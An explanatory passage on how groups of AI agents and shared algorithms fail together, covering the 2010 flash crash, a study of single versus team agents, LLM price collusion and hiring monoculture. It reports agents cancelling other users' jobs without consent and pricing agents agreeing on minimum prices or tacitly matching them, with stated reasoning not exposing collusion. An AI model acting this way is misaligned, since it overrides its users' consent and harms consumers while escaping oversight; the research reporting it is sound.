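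Safety measures then contributed to a second crisis. Many firms' programs paused automatically when prices moved beyond preset thresholds, so that staff could find out what was happening. Such a pause protects the firm, but so many firms withdrew together that some shares had almost no buyers. Orders were then filled at the absurd prices of placeholder quotes, which firms post to satisfy a duty to quote continuously, and some shares changed hands for a cent or for $100,000. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 still traded within 10% of their earlier price. The exchanges cancelled the worst trades, more than 20,000 in all.

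The market-wide halts that existed in 2010 did not trigger that day. The SEC quickly approved halts for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share on all US markets for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five. Regulators later lowered the market-wide thresholds, and since 2013 a 7% fall in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close has normally stopped US share trading for 15 minutes, as it did several times in March 2020.

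### One agent for each user, or one for everyone

The traders of 2010 were competitors. Agents whose users would gladly compromise can also spoil a shared resource. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared a single AI agent that served a whole group with a team in which every user had a separate agent. They tested up to five models on 77 scenarios, usually 20 times each, in four settings:

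- researchers who share a budget for AI use that is too small for all their jobs
- developers who each want a fix added to shared code before a deadline
- urgent patients who need appointments at a fully booked clinic
- friends or colleagues who place a joint food order or book a trip

In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens, but the budget was 100 million. Their agents could start jobs and cancel or shrink anyone's jobs. In the main version of the team, the agents could message each other. The table gives average scores for two of Anthropic's models.

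| Setting | What the score measures | Opus 5: one agent | Opus 5: team | Sonnet 5: one agent | Sonnet 5: team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Shared code | Value of the fixes merged, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

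In the fourth setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent followed it about twice as often as the teams did.

The causes varied. With the research budget, many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually had higher total scores than runs without it, even though particular users were worse off.

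Teams also sometimes failed when they had the information they needed. In 80% of the clinic cases where Opus 5's team failed a patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end. In the joint orders, the user's request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often acted before the message arrived, so it had the request in view only 47–67% of the time. Opus 5's clinic team did better when its agents had no messaging and relied on shared patient notes (81.0%) than when they could message each other (69.5%).

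The single agent is a demanding baseline because it receives every user's request, which is impossible where users keep secrets from each other. The scores came from automatic logs, but a Claude model judged whether agents had obtained consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones.

### High prices that nobody agreed on

Sellers' agents can also do harm by coordinating too well. Economists often study this with a repeated game in which sellers of the same product set prices and customers buy from the cheapest. Competition should push the price down towards cost, but a high price can last without any agreement if every seller expects a price cut to start a price war.

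Suppose that two sellers share a profit of m per round at the high price, and each values next round's profit at δ times this round's. A seller that undercuts the other slightly gets nearly the whole m once, and nothing after that. Keeping the high price pays if:

(m ÷ 2) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) ≥ m, which means δ ≥ 1/2

With three sellers, the discount factor δ has to be at least 2/3 to sustain high prices. Each seller can work this out alone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows in a pricing model that such prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because an impatient agent has more reason to undercut.

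*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) recounts simulations published in 2020 in which simple learning programs already behaved this way. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites evidence from real markets, a study of German petrol stations that competed in local pairs. Margins rose after both stations in a pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

Language models can do the same. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which three to eight agents each tried to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites an experiment in which firms run by language models divided up product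 markets without communicating.

This would be hard to stop with a separate gate for each seller. Every agent could prove that it had sent its rivals no messages, and that its price was above cost and below any legal maximum. Competition law has a similar limitation because it generally requires an agreement. Reading the agents' stated reasoning is not enough either. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level. To recognise the harm, somebody has to estimate the competitive price, which requires cost data from all the sellers.

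The laboratory games are much simpler than real markets. They have few sellers, and the same model often runs all of them. The games show that agents can reach high prices without an agreement, but they don't measure how often this happens in shops.

### The same answer everywhere

Agents built on one model tend to act alike even when they have nothing to gain from it. In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all began polling it automatically, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests.

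*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports a simple way to break up such behaviour. Groups of nine agents shared a resource and could complete eight jobs. The researchers gave some groups no number, some one number that all nine agents saw, and others a different number for each agent.

| Model | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
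|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 6.00 jobs | 5.12 jobs | 7.25 jobs |
| Gemini | 5.04 jobs | 5.50 jobs | 7.25 jobs |

With Sol, the agents requested one of the options 160 times out of 216 when they shared a number and 158 times when they did not. The total barely changed, but without a shared number the agents within each group no longer all chose alike. Testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed this difference. The method does not work with every model, since a third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever number it was given.

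The equivalent for people is an applicant whom every employer rejects. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm, who was rejected repeatedly and eventually learned that all the firms used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Sharing an algorithm can also hurt employers. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that firms with a common algorithm may hire weaker applicants than firms that each use a separate, less accurate method.

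*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in real decisions. The data cover about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used the vendor pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and a model for each position determines whether to recommend them. The models reject 41.8% of applications on average, and a person is unlikely to review those afterwards.

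If every position turned down 41.8% of applicants independently, the share rejected from all of k positions would be 0.418ᵏ, or 3.1% for four applications and 0.016% for ten. The actual shares were 10% and 4%. Bommasani and colleagues also found an excess when they used each position's own rejection rate to account for differences in selectivity. A second application therefore helps less than it would if the decisions were independent, just as a second proof checker helps less when its errors overlap with the first's.

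One reason is that the results of an applicant's games stay on file for 330 days, so most models score an applicant on the same data. A few employers also share the model itself. Forty-two models served positions at more than one company, and an applicant rejected by such a model at one company was automatically rejected at the other.

Some of the excess may not come from sharing a vendor, because separate assessors would also tend to reject the same weak applicants. For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an earlier experiment with 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, in which rejections matched the prediction for independent decisions. But that experiment's designers had made the applications about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that would make employers agree. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the excess comes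 from the vendor.

In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, even the least successful applicant got recommendations from 52 models. But applicants had to apply for 25 positions to bring their risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. No employer could have noticed this from its own files, which show only that it declined someone its model did not recommend.

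### Who could act on the whole

**Shared limits.** The operator of the power line could require every agent to reserve power before using it, and Ana's lenders could be required to consult a shared register of loans. Like a company's ledger, the register would have to check and record each loan in one step. A law would probably also have to require every lender to use it. Every lender's proof would then assume that the register is correct. If it wrongly listed a loan that Ana had repaid, all the lenders would refuse her.

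Limits per agent also depend on identifying each agent correctly. A company that registered twice on the industrial estate would get two allowances. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe such false identities as a particular danger where agents meet on the open internet. No authority there can require agents to identify themselves or order them to stop. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to cap their own agents' rate of action and total consumption, but concede that the right thresholds are hard to determine. Such caps limit the damage one organisation can do, but the total across all organisations may still be too high.

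**Halts.** The five-second pause in 2010 worked because the exchange ran the E-Mini market and could stop all trading in it at once. When individual firms paused their own trading, everyone else kept trading with fewer buyers. Later halts therefore covered every US market. But with a common halt, false data or a badly chosen threshold can stop everyone from trading, including people who urgently need to sell.

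**A coordinator.** For the research budget, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. In groups of four and eight, the teams then did better than the single agent. Other improvements needed no central agent:

- In the clinic, instructions to book patients the same day, act on information from other callers and finish the booking before ending the call raised Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%.
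- For joint orders, software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages rescued 73.1% of Opus 5's failed runs. Simply running them again rescued 45.5%, and letting only a lead agent check out did hardly better, at 47.4%.

An employer or a clinic has the authority to impose such rules. It is less clear who could impose them among strangers. A coordinator that sees every request can also expose or mishandle all of them through one mistake. In some markets, coordination is itself harmful. An agent that set prices for all the sellers would be running a cartel, and a vendor that screens applicants for many employers already has some of a coordinator's power over who gets an interview.

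**Monitoring outcomes.** A competition authority could watch prices and costs, and a labour regulator could count applicants whom every employer rejects. Both would need records from many firms, and collecting them would create a store of sensitive data that attackers would want. Reid and colleagues report that the infrastructure to monitor the whole population of agents on the open internet does not yet exist.

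Whoever monitors the decisions must also look beyond the totals, which can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all of pymetrics' positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. The ratio is 0.90, and US guidelines call for scrutiny below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, 10.6% of positions fell significantly below 0.8 for Black applicants, and these positions had received about a quarter of all Black applicants' applications. The researchers could make both comparisons only because pymetrics gave them the data, under an agreement that denied the company any veto over their findings. Their access ended on 31 December 2025.
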